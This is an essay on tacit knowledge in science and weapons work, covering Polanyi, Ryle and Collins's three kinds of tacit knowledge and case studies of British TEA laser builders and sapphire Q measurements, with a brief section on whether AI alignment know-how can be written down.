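# Tacit knowledge in building scientific apparatus and weapons

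## What tacit knowledge is and how researchers detect it

In the early 1970s, physicists in Britain built a new type of carbon dioxide laser from descriptions in scientific journals, but it produced no beam. The lead from the capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, which no circuit diagram showed. Even some physicists with working lasers had kept the lead short only because they were copying a laser that worked. The sociologist Harry Collins, who visited the laboratories and retold the episode in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), uses the term "tacit knowledge" for what the journal readers lacked.

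Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have but have not put into words, symbols or diagrams, and perhaps cannot. Explicit knowledge is information that people can store, copy and pass on in documents or files. Both definitions follow a 1995 article on nuclear weapons by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007). Some tacit knowledge could still be written down, but the rest has to be passed on in another way. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) says this usually happens through personal contact between scientists. A carrier is a person, sample, document, machine or theory that takes know-how from one group or period to another.

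If building a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, a stolen blueprint is less useful than it seems, and a laboratory that loses its experienced staff may no longer be able to build what its own files describe.

### Polanyi's account

Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, was a Hungarian-born physical chemist who turned to philosophy in middle age. He also knew industry first-hand, and Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, lists him among the owners of several patents. Beira quotes his remark in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that even the manufacture of cloth and steel involves some "unspecifiable know-how". In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi explains that an apprentice who watches and imitates the master picks up rules of the craft "which are not explicitly known to the master himself" (reproduced in the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*).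 He concluded that such an art disappears once a generation stops practising it, because no prescription for it exists.

His later book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which grew out of lectures at Yale in 1962, starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognize a familiar face among a million but cannot say how.

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explained the gap between what people know and what they can tell by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person attends to one thing, the focal object, by relying on many others, the subsidiary clues. For example, a blindfolded person exploring with a stick at first feels it jerk against the hand. With practice, the person stops noticing the jerks and feels the tip of the stick knocking against an object. The person still relies on the pressure on the palm, but is aware of it only through what it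 reveals about the object.

On this account, nobody can be aware of a thing in both ways at once. A batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball, and a speaker who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound loses track of its meaning. This also makes tacit knowledge hard to put into words, because people must attend to a clue to describe it, and it then no longer works as a clue.

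Polanyi found the same structure in recognition. British police at the time assembled pictures of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but still used each picture as only one lead among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

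Polanyi accepted that some of the clues can be uncovered. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, he granted, and somebody might discover how cyclists keep their balance. But he argued that people ride well before anyone has made that discovery, and that a learner given a list of separate movements must still find out how to combine them. His slogan is less careful than this argument. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's later work, points out that the slogan does not settle whether people cannot tell what they know at a particular moment or can never tell it. Polanyi's examples support the first reading much better than the second.

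He also made a much broader claim, that all knowledge is ultimately tacit, because a sentence conveys nothing until somebody understands it, and understanding is a tacit act. That may well be right, but since it applies to every document, it cannot explain why readers of one article get a laser to work and readers of another fail.

### The politics behind the idea

Polanyi had a political reason to care about knowledge that people cannot write down. In 1935 he talked with the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin, who argued that the ultimate aim of science was to serve practical and economic needs. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, reports that Polanyi looked back on the conversation as decisive. Four years later the British scientist J. D. Bernal called for the state to plan research in *The Social Function of Science*, and in 1940 Polanyi and others founded a society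 to defend the freedom of science. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, tacit knowledge was central to this campaign. If research know-how was too personal for a state to possess, only people who had done research could manage it.

Polanyi does make the argument in *The Republic of Science* (1962), where he wrote that nobody can explicitly formulate the methods of scientific inquiry, so they pass only from master to apprentice, as an art does. But most of the essay argues against central direction of science on other grounds. Polanyi compared scientists to people working on a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching for the next piece that the others' progress makes possible. He argued that a central director would only slow them down and could not foresee which research would prove useful. When he and Bertrand Russell were asked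 on a BBC programme in January 1945 what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

So the case against planning and the concept of tacit knowledge do not depend on each other. There is still reason to treat claims about unwritten skill with care. Michael Polanyi, who named the concept, was a scientist arguing that outsiders could not run science, and later claims often come from people in a similar position.

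### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle reached a similar idea through a different argument. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing certain facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his main argument, a regress. Suppose that to act intelligently a person must first consider a proposition about how to act. People can also consider a proposition well or badly. To consider it intelligently, they would first have to consider another proposition, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin. Ryle also argued that no set of truths would make a stupid player clever just by being told to him.

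Philosophers mostly took the distinction between knowing how and knowing that for granted until Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their analysis, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if there is a way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. Defenders of this view answer the regress by denying that people must contemplate a fact to use it. Someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing opens the door, without thinking about it.

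Stanley and Williamson proposed in 2001 that knowing how to do something is knowing a true proposition about how to do it. Swimming is a difficult case for this view. An instructor can point at a swimmer and tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a true proposition about how to swim but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the swimmer knows the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation", a way of grasping it that the beginner lacks. Critics reply that this is just know-how under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to explain the phrase by comparing a practical grasp to a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the system can already execute. The dispute remains open. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, found no reason to take the 2001 proposal seriously, and Navarro (2021),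 in *Knowing how to*, describes it as highly contested.

The outcome of this debate matters less than one might expect to anyone trying to copy an apparatus, because both sides accept that a beginning swimmer sinks. They disagree over whether someone who can swim has a fact, grasped in a special way, or something other than a fact. Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that also differs from the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge. The laser's need for a short lead is a clear case of knowing that, yet for some time nobody had put it in writing.

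### How researchers infer what nobody has written down

Since tacit knowledge leaves no text to inspect, researchers have to infer it, and they do so mainly in two ways.

One method is to compare attempts at copying a device. The researcher finds out which groups worked from documents alone and which also dealt with people who had already built one. If only the groups with personal contact succeed, contact presumably supplied something that the documents lacked. Early cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for nuclear physics, are an example. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on its machine, yet Dennis writes that builders elsewhere often failed unless they had one of Lawrence's students. When Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimenter, decided to build a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked. The comparison works best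 where success is easy to see, as with a laser, which either produces a beam or does not.

It cannot show what kind of knowledge was missing, which may be only an unpublished fact. In Carrigan's account of Iran's uranium centrifuges, many of the machines lost their balance and destroyed themselves, and the engineers did not know why. They eventually traced the fault to technicians who had assembled the parts with bare hands, because a trace of sweat is enough to wreck a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. Carrigan offers the episode as an example of the importance of tacit knowledge, but anyone who knew the remedy, wearing fabric gloves, could have passed it on in a short written note.

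Scientists sometimes withhold information deliberately. In *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), a member of the laboratory that invented the TEA laser says that published articles contain "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins (2001) puts concealed knowledge, along with details that journals have no room for, in a separate category of little philosophical interest. He also acknowledges that an unsuccessful group may lack the right equipment or specimens. A visit to a working laboratory can solve any of these problems, so success after a visit does not show which one caused the earlier failure. A cleaner experiment would be to give newcomers a complete account and see whether they still fail, but historical cases seldom meet those conditions.

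Some builders kept the lead short without knowing that it mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises the objection that nobody seems to have known anything about it, so it is unclear why the case should count as knowledge. Collins calls this unrecognised knowledge: a step that makes a process work although its practitioners do not realise its importance. Philosophers have reason to worry about the label, but it does not affect whether a description is enough to build from, since the step decided the result and the description left it out.

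In the other method, a researcher asks experts how they reach a judgement and finds that they cannot state rules that would let a newcomer reach it too. Polanyi's examples were doctors, who learn to apply the textbook's list of symptoms only by seeing patients, and taxonomists, who need years of practice before they can classify new insects. Nuclear weapons designers give similar accounts. Dennis estimates that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a designer, and designers call what the newcomer acquires in that time judgement.

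Such testimony is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the witnesses may benefit from it. A designer who tells an interviewer that nobody could write down his judgement is also giving a reason to keep employing designers. He may be sincere, and he may be right, but researchers cannot tell from an interview alone whether an expert is unable to explain his judgement or has never had a reason to try.

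Psychologists avoided the problem of motive, at least on a small scale. In an experiment that Polanyi cites, Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. The experimenters measured what people could do separately from what they said, and the subjects had no job to protect by withholding what they knew. The result establishes that people can know more than they can tell. It also counts against the stronger inference that nobody can state what an expert cannot, because the experimenters had a written list of the shock syllables.

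### Why the question now arises for AI

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and current chatbots and software agents run on such models. Learning to continue text does not by itself make a model follow instructions or refuse to help with a crime. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits its developers intend. For language models, much of this work is further training, in which developers write or select example answers, score the model's own answers, adjust the model towards the better ones and test the result. Papers describe these methods but can easily omit the choices involved, such as which examples to use or when an odd test result is worth a week's investigation. This raises the questions of how much alignment know-how anyone has written down and whether a new team could do the work from the documents. Experience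 with today's models might also mislead people who work on AI systems built on different principles. If researchers had a theory of why a training method works, they could in principle use it to work out what to change, and the theory would then carry the know-how over to the new systems.

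## Three kinds of tacit knowledge and the disputes over them

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by what keeps people from explaining it. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could explain but do not, such as a trade secret. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body and brain, such as balancing on a bicycle, which cyclists struggle to explain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it only by taking part in that community.

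In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his 2011 reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins recalls that he had not heard of Polanyi when he first wrote about the British laser builders. He had described their learning as more like picking up a language than gathering pieces of information, and a referee told him that his subject was tacit knowledge. He now thinks that everything he wrote about tacit knowledge before the book mixed the three kinds together.

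### What makes knowledge explicit

Collins begins with explicit knowledge, which he believes nobody had properly analysed. His basic unit is the string, meaning any physical thing with a pattern, such as ink on a page, sound waves in the air or the marks that waves leave on a beach. A string has no meaning until somebody interprets it. Collins avoids words like "symbol" because using them would assume the meaning he wants to explain. On his account, knowledge is explicit to the extent that strings can carry it from one person to another in the right circumstances.

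The notion is so broad that it makes a shove in the shoulder a form of communication, as Taber (2013) points out in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*. Collins also has no theory of why some strings are easier to understand than others. He calls his term for this, "affordance", a "conceptual bandage".

His four senses of making something explicit are more useful. Elaboration means giving a longer account where a short one has failed. Transformation means changing the physical form of the string, as when a programmer turns a written formula into code that a machine can run. Mechanisation means building a machine that does the task, and scientific explanation means stating the causes that make the process work.

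Balancing on a bicycle shows how these differ. Polanyi gave a rule for it, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* reproduces. A rider who tips to one side must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of imbalance. The rule follows from elementary mechanics. Gravity pulls a leaning bicycle further over, and riding in a curve towards the lean tends to push it upright. The two effects cancel when v²/r = g tan α, where r is the radius of the curve and g the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles in radians, this gives r ≈ v²/(gα). A cyclist who travels at 5 metres per second and leans by two degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 73 metres. The required radius halves if the lean doubles to four degrees, and quadruples if the speed doubles instead.

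So science can explain balancing, at least in outline. Engineers have mechanised it too. Robots could already ride bicycles when *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Philosophia Scientiæ's call for papers on Collins's book, came out. But elaboration fails, because no amount of text would let anyone estimate the angle, work out the radius and turn the handlebars in the time it takes to fall. With the laser, elaboration would have worked without explanation, since an instruction to keep the top lead short would have helped a builder who had no idea why it mattered.

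Because of such differences, Soler and Zwart (2013) argue in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* that anyone who calls knowledge explicit or tacit should say for whom, when and in which of the four senses. Balancing on a bicycle, for example, is explicit knowledge for an engineer with a formula but tacit knowledge for the child riding it.

Catinaud (2015), in *Sur la distinction entre les connaissances explicites et les connaissances tacites*, favours abandoning the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Even a statement that seems explicit, such as that the Eiffel Tower is 324 metres high, conveys nothing to a person who cannot read the language. By 2013 Collins had reduced explicit knowledge to two features: people can perceive the means that carry it, and it can travel to distant places. Catinaud argues that these features either fit no real case or fit tacit knowledge as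 well, so knowledge differs only in how easy it is to communicate. Turner (2012), in *Making the Tacit Explicit*, argues that experts construct a statement for a particular audience rather than retrieve ready-made sentences from their tacit knowledge.

Both are right that no document works for every reader, but some tacit knowledge is much easier to put into words than other kinds. One sentence about the top lead would have served most physicists trying to build the laser, but nobody has found one that does the same for someone learning to ride a bicycle.

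### Relational tacit knowledge

Collins calls relational tacit knowledge the weak kind, because it resists telling least. People leave it untold for several reasons.

People conceal some tacit knowledge. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's system of lean manufacturing, refused for years to set out its principles because he feared Toyota would lose its advantage, according to Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a summary of Collins's book for business readers.

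Other knowledge is easy to show but awkward to describe. A potter can teach an apprentice which shade of orange means a kiln is hot enough by pointing to it. *Troubling the Tacit* (Amidon 2022), a review essay on the book, lists this as a separate sub-type, in which the learner needs the object and a guide.

Another kind of knowledge stays tacit because spelling it out would take too much work. A storekeeper who remembers where thousands of parts are could list them all, but colleagues find it quicker to ask. Commoncog reports that researchers who study how experts make decisions often need weeks or months to put one kind of expertise into words. Few laboratories would spend that long on a procedure when they could invite a visitor who knows it.

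Collins calls it "mismatched saliences" when the teller does not realise what the listener needs. The Iranian technicians who ruined centrifuge rotors by handling the parts with bare hands may be an example. Anyone used to such work would have taken gloves for granted and might not have thought to mention them.

The last sub-type is unrecognised knowledge. Some laser builders, for example, copied a short lead without knowing that it mattered, and Fogbank, a material in American nuclear warheads, turned out to depend on an impurity. Amidon's own research with firefighters shows how an outsider can uncover something similar. Amidon filmed a crew searching a floor of a building in a training fire and noticed that they kept stopping for 5 to 30 seconds at a time. The firefighters remembered moving continuously and could not explain the pauses when they watched the video without sound. Amidon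 then matched the sound to the pictures and found that they stopped whenever the incident commander spoke on the radio. The firefighters then said that they could not hear the radio over the noise of their own work.

Collins now says that much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational, meaning that it could have been put into words but wasn't. His best-known case therefore does not show that nobody could have written a sufficient description.

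Taber objects that relational knowledge is not tacit and calls it an "interloper" in the scheme. On this view, if one person knows a fact and keeps it from another, the first has explicit knowledge and the second is ignorant. Collins had already explained in 2011 that he counts such knowledge as tacit because, until somebody tells it, the learner has to deal with the person who knows, as with the other kinds. That is a good enough reason to include it in a study of how know-how passes between people. Taber's objection also does not cover unrecognised knowledge, which is explicit to nobody. But that sub-type is awkward for Collins too, because people cannot tell others what they have not yet discovered.

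Soler and Zwart make a more constructive criticism. They find a serious asymmetry between relational knowledge and the other two kinds, and they propose a new name for it. If a laser builder mentions the short lead to a visitor but leaves it out of an article, the fact becomes explicit for the visitor but stays tacit for the article's readers. Whether balancing can be put into words does not depend in this way on who is talking to whom. Soler and Zwart also ask whether knowledge can change from one kind to another over time, a possibility they say Collins did not consider.

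The sociologist Michael Lynch thinks this blurred boundary deserves more attention than the classification. In *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, Lynch (2013) says that people exploit the ambiguity between tacit and explicit knowledge in labour conflicts and in defending the autonomy of professions. Workers are harder to replace if they say that nobody could write their skill down, and a manager who says it can be written down may be preparing to replace them. Lynch would study how people use the distinction in such disputes instead of treating tacit knowledge as something that individuals or groups possess.

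That is a sound warning about testimony, including that of weapons designers. But the question of what a group needs to know remains, because a laser with too long a lead produces no beam, regardless of what anyone gains by saying so.

Not every apparatus gives such a clear result. In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, Pinch (2013) finds a tension between Collins's treatment of tacit knowledge as real and his idea of the experimenter's regress. The regress is a circle in which scientists judge a result by whether the experiment was done competently, and judge that competence by the result. When scientists disagree about the right result, an observer cannot independently tell which group has the necessary skill.

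### Somatic tacit knowledge

People learn to balance on a bicycle through practice and guidance, which gradually change their nerves and muscles in ways they cannot describe. Collins puts this kind of tacit knowledge in the middle of his scale. He agrees with Polanyi that riders cannot tell how they ride, but he thinks this is because of the limits of human bodies, not the nature of the knowledge.

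One of Collins's examples is cycling on the Moon. Gravity there is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, so a bicycle would take more than twice as long to topple and the rider would have more time to think. Another example is typing, because skilled typists slow down if they pay attention to the keys, while a machine can follow explicit rules at full speed. Collins also mentions an episode of *Star Trek* in which the android Data sees a series of dance steps once and repeats them perfectly. Most people would have to practise for a long time, which Collins attributes to their slower brains.

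*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins's account describes tasks rather than knowledge. A skilled typist, a beginner searching for each key and a robot may all produce the same page, though the typist knows the keys tacitly, the beginner knows them explicitly and the robot perhaps knows nothing. Collins's account also implies, oddly, that if engineers build a robot that can ride a bicycle, every human cyclist's knowledge becomes a little less tacit, even if the cyclists never hear of the robot.

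Collins had already partly answered this kind of criticism. He wrote that he studies knowledge as "stuff" that passes between people, and that what it is like to have it is a separate matter. But he also insists that only humans know anything, and he conceded that he had not found the right way to combine the two claims.

It helps anyone trying to reproduce a device to ask separately whether a person can describe a skill and whether the task requires it. A robot that rides a bicycle doesn't make the cyclist's skill any easier to describe, but it can remove the need for that skill. This happens in black-boxing, where somebody builds a skill into a machine that others can use without having the skill themselves.

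Soler and Zwart found a gap in Collins's scheme when they divided relational knowledge into sub-types. The scheme does not seem to have a place for tacit knowledge that is both intellectual and individual. An example might be a mathematician's sense of which line of proof will succeed, which does not depend on muscles or reaction times and which colleagues may not share.

Collins might class an experienced weapons designer's judgement as somatic knowledge, since that category includes the brain, but his examples of somatic knowledge are about speed and coordination. He has said plainly that individual insight does not interest him. As a sociologist, he wants to know why a group takes up one person's idea and ignores another's. That is a reasonable choice of subject, but it leaves out the designer's judgement, and losing that could matter more than losing any manual skill.

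### Collective tacit knowledge

A cyclist who can balance still has to get through traffic. At a busy junction, the cyclist must make eye contact with drivers in a way that secures safe passage without provoking them. In a passage that Commoncog quotes, Collins says that riding in Amsterdam differs from riding in London, Rome or Delhi, and that people in China ride at night without lights in a way that would seem suicidal in the West. Changing gear, by contrast, is much the same everywhere. Collins criticises the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus for treating traffic, in their well-known five-stage account of how drivers become experts, as just one more thing to master after the gears.

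Collins locates the strong kind of tacit knowledge in society. In Taber's summary, society connects people's brains much as a brain connects its neurons, and individuals are parasites on the knowledge society holds. The dancing of Data, the android in Star Trek, illustrates how this kind differs from somatic knowledge. Data copies the steps flawlessly and then improvises just as well in the ballroom, which Collins thinks was a mistake by the scriptwriters. Whether a new step is inventive or just ugly depends on the partner, the place and the fashion, and Data has not lived among people long enough to know.

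Collins argues that conventions cannot be fully written down, because rules can never contain all the rules for applying them. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, 12, 14, 16. If somebody tells them to "add a 2 each time", they could still obey by writing 82, 822, 8222. In a cheer for a sports team, the correct continuation is "who do we appreciate?" Collins concludes that people know how to continue because they share a form of life, an idea he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

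*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* answers that Collins has misread Wittgenstein. The possibility that somebody could misunderstand an explanation does not make it incomplete, because in ordinary cases nobody has any doubt. This argument is persuasive when the writer and reader have had the same schooling. But a document sent to another laboratory may reach readers who do misunderstand it, and then it matters what they have in common with the writer.

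The philosopher Stephen Turner disputes the idea that people share a tacit framework. In *Tacitness in Practice Theory*, Turner (2013) revisits an argument he first made in 1994. Scholars often reason that people must share a framework because they could not communicate without one. Turner accepts that communication needs something tacit, but he asks how the same framework could get into each person's head. Ordinary explicit communication is full of errors. A tacit framework would have to pass from person to person far more accurately, and no known process could do that.

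Turner's alternative is habit. Each learner acts, gets feedback from other people and from the world, and adjusts until the performance is acceptable. This training makes people behave similarly, but what produces the behaviour inside each of them may differ. Objects can also shape habits. Turner remarks that when American Indians took up riding, their skill may have owed little or nothing to European traditions of horsemanship, although the horses came from Europe.

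Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, directs this argument at Collins. Turner says Collins has evidence only for something social, meaning that people interact, but treats it as evidence for something collective. The cyclist in Amsterdam fits Turner's account well, because after a few weeks of drivers hooting and other cyclists swerving, the newcomer rides much as the locals do.

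Before this exchange, Collins had compared the social to gravity in Newton's physics. Nobody could see gravity or say how it worked, but it had consequences, and physicists used it to explain other things. The comparison makes the social seem better supported than it is. Newton's law predicted how far and how fast things would move. But the main consequence Collins can point to is that newcomers have to join in before they can act correctly, and Turner's habits would produce that too. Collective knowledge in Collins's sense therefore remains unproven. Both accounts support the more modest claim that a newcomer needs time among people who already know how to behave.

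Such time seems to have mattered at Toyota. Ohno's book on the company's system came out in English in 1988. Commoncog reports that competitors could not reproduce the system from the book or even by hiring Toyota's experts, although new employees at Toyota soon picked it up. Commoncog takes this as a sign that the knowledge was in the organisation, but the competitors may also have lacked suitable suppliers or the will to reorganise their factories.

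Writers disagree about whether collective knowledge must stay tacit. In 2010 Collins said that traffic conventions are "unknowable to any entity but humans" (quoted on the blog Knowledge Problem, 2010). Taber doubts this, arguing that if people can detect the cues that tell them how to behave, somebody could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. Collins was more cautious in his reply to his reviewers. He said that nobody can make this knowledge explicit by small steps from what people understand now, but that a genius might explain the social tomorrow. He has since extended the argument to language models. Because these models are trained on human writing, the question is much harder to settle by intuition in their case.

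### Obstacles and remedies

A single skill usually involves all three kinds, so neither baking nor laser building belongs under just one. In an appendix to the book, Collins analyses the work of a master baker and finds that machines could take over much of it, but that judging which loaves are good enough depends on what the community accepts.

The three kinds also rank differently by how hard they are to write down than by how hard they are to acquire. People begin absorbing collective knowledge at birth and hardly notice, although it is the hardest kind to write down. A newcomer can go without relational knowledge, the easiest kind to write down, for years if nobody thinks to pass it on.

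| Kind | Obstacle to telling it | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Secrecy, cost, a wrong guess about what the other person knows, the need to see the object, or a step nobody has noticed | Telling, showing or writing it down; for an unnoticed step, somebody must first find it by comparison or experiment |
| Somatic | Human bodies and brains cannot follow the instructions fast enough | Practice with guidance, or a machine that does the task |
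| Collective | The right action depends on conventions that vary and change with the community | Time spent in the community; for a written version, an explanation of social life that Collins thinks nobody yet has |

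## How the skill of building lasers and measuring sapphire spread

A gas laser works by sending an electric discharge through a gas, which absorbs energy and releases some of it as a beam. Gas at higher pressure can give a more powerful beam, but the discharge then tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. Many laboratories worked on this problem in the late 1960s, but none had announced a laser that ran above about half an atmosphere. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced one that ran at full atmospheric pressure. Its designers used electrical pulses too short for an arc to form, and they kept the voltage manageable by sending the current across the laser instead of along it. The design was therefore called the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. Origin had run a first version in 1968, but it stayed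 secret for two years.

The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. A later design, the double discharge laser, used a small discharge to prepare the gas for the main one. Building this version could take several weeks because some parts were hard to machine. Neither was a large project for a physics department, so money does not explain why newcomers found the laser so hard to build.

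### Seven British laboratories

In the summer of 1971 Collins looked for every British laboratory that had built a TEA laser or was building one. He asked each laboratory for the names of others and found seven, two run by the government and five in universities. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications and searched for articles that cited the original papers. The questionnaire turned up three of the seven laboratories, the grant applications four and the citation search one, and none of these methods turned up a new one. He interviewed members of all seven, and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

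Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Most British physicists first heard of the device from a short note in New Scientist in January 1970. The first full journal article followed in June, after another version was rejected because the referee did not find it particularly interesting. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with one that already had a working laser. Collins traced twelve transfers of information between laboratories. In four, people moved for a long period as visiting fellows, students on placement or temporary staff. The rest relied on shorter visits and telephone calls.

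Whether a laboratory could get this help depended a good deal on whom its members knew. Six of the twelve links grew out of earlier exchanges about other lasers or electronics. One began because a physicist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the laboratory he wanted to learn from. Only one started with a letter to strangers, and that link seemed fragile until students began to go there on placements.

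Two of the people Collins interviewed said they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Thornton (2006), in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine*, quotes a more general claim from Collins's book *Changing Order* (1985) that no scientist succeeded when the informant was a middleman. According to the same passage, learners seldom succeeded without extended contact, and some failed even with it.

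### What people withheld and what they could not tell

Some of the difficulty was secrecy. No laboratory refused a visit outright, and nearly all told Collins that anyone could come and look around. One visitor, however, found that his hosts would show him roughly what their apparatus looked like but not how they used it to damage mirrors. One scientist said that he had always told the truth, but not the whole truth. Some hosts answered every question but volunteered nothing, which works well against newcomers because they don't yet know which questions matter.

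The universities behaved this way mainly because they were competing with each other. Small groups feared that larger ones would pick up their ideas and move ahead faster. Not knowing about one another mattered much less. When the universities learned from Collins's interviews who else was building the laser, they arranged no new contacts, and when he passed on news of useful progress at one laboratory to another, that had no effect either. Most of the help within Britain came from a government defence laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon. It was so far ahead that it had little to fear from the universities, though the enquiries eventually became a burden.

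Even a completely frank host could fail to pass on what mattered, because the laser's inventors did not understand it. One scientist told Collins that he had four theories of how the device worked and that they contradicted each other. The double discharge design came out of an attempt to improve the first design. The developers replaced rows of pins with fins, then put trigger wires near the fins to disturb the electric field. The discharge improved, but not for the reason they had expected. Later a scientist from Origin looked at another laboratory's laser and saw that its success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people then thought insignificant. He said he noticed this only because of previous experience.

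Inductance, a circuit's tendency to oppose sudden changes in current, also caused the lasers with long leads to fail. Longer wires have more inductance, which matters a great deal in a device that needs very fast pulses. The capacitor that supplied the pulse was big and heavy, so builders who had only a circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench, Collins told Physics Today. People who had visited a working laser had seen a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor up near the top electrode, and they built one too.

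The laboratory that supplied the design for one double discharge laser specified the shape of its electrodes with a set of equations, known as Rogowski profiles, and left the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very accurately. One laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked, so such accuracy was unnecessary. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

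Knowing what to ignore was a large part of the skill. Thornton retells an episode from *Changing Order* in which the physicist Bob Harrison, who already had one working laser, built a second. Collins, who was watching, noticed that some of its wires were thinner, and a graduate student agreed that this might spoil the discharge. Harrison ignored the difference, and he was right. Collins thought that without Harrison's sense of what to ignore, they might have spent months checking such differences. Thornton argues that no document could contain this knowledge, because a list of everything that does not matter would be endless.

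That is true of a complete list, but readers don't need one. Readers of an article about lasers will not worry about the colour of the laboratory walls. They may well worry about how accurately the electrodes must be made, and a sentence saying that banister rail will do would have spared one laboratory a lot of trouble.

### How strong the laser evidence is

The published articles were a poor test of how much writing can convey. In 1974 Collins wrote that at least the early ones were meant as little more than claims to priority, and some physicists told him that the articles would have been more misleading than helpful. His later account is more favorable. In the 2021 interview with Physics Today he recalled that the journals had contained "very good information", but that nobody succeeded without having spent time in a laboratory with a working laser. The 1974 paper deserves more weight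 because he wrote it closer to the events, although the later account makes a stronger case for tacit knowledge. The 1974 paper also lists telephone calls among the ways in which people learned, so somebody had put at least some of the knowledge into words.

By the time the 1974 paper came out, a much fuller article had appeared in the Review of Scientific Instruments, with scale drawings, coordinates for the electrodes, instructions for making the cutting tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it. This could have been the experiment missing from the historical record, but the group began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to pay somebody else to machine them. Collins's paper went to press before anyone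 knew how this turned out.

Collins studied only seven laboratories in one country, all working on one device, and did not present them as typical. He picked a new field with visible hardware because tacit knowledge would be easier to spot there than in an older field, where scientists would have absorbed much of it as students. He also accepted that a laboratory might one day build the laser from published sources, or reinvent it without reading anything. Grimbledon and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind Origin in building a double discharge laser.

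The failed middlemen are the best evidence that people had to pass on more than the particulars. Yet there were only two such cases in 1974, and a person who has never built a laser can forget to mention a short lead as easily as a journal article can leave it out. The study does support the practical rule that a group copying a new device should expect to need somebody who has made one work.

### The quality factor of sapphire

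Collins's second well-known case is the measurement of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Q describes how slowly an object's vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. It equals 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. If an object vibrates f times a second, the size of its vibration halves in Q ln 2/(πf) seconds.

For about twenty years before 1999, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported Q values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷. The crystals Collins saw in use vibrated around 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the vibration takes about 37 minutes to fall by half with the Russian Q, and less than five minutes with the best Western Q.

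The difference mattered to physicists who were planning new detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space from accelerating massive bodies. They wanted mirrors made of a material with a very high Q, because they ring at a very pure pitch and add less noise at other frequencies. If the Russians were right, sapphire was the best material known. But some Western physicists had doubts. Social ties with Russian science were weak, and the Russian crystals might have been specially grown for military use, since the early work had been for gyroscopes in cruise missiles. The Moscow group apparently did nothing to clear this up.

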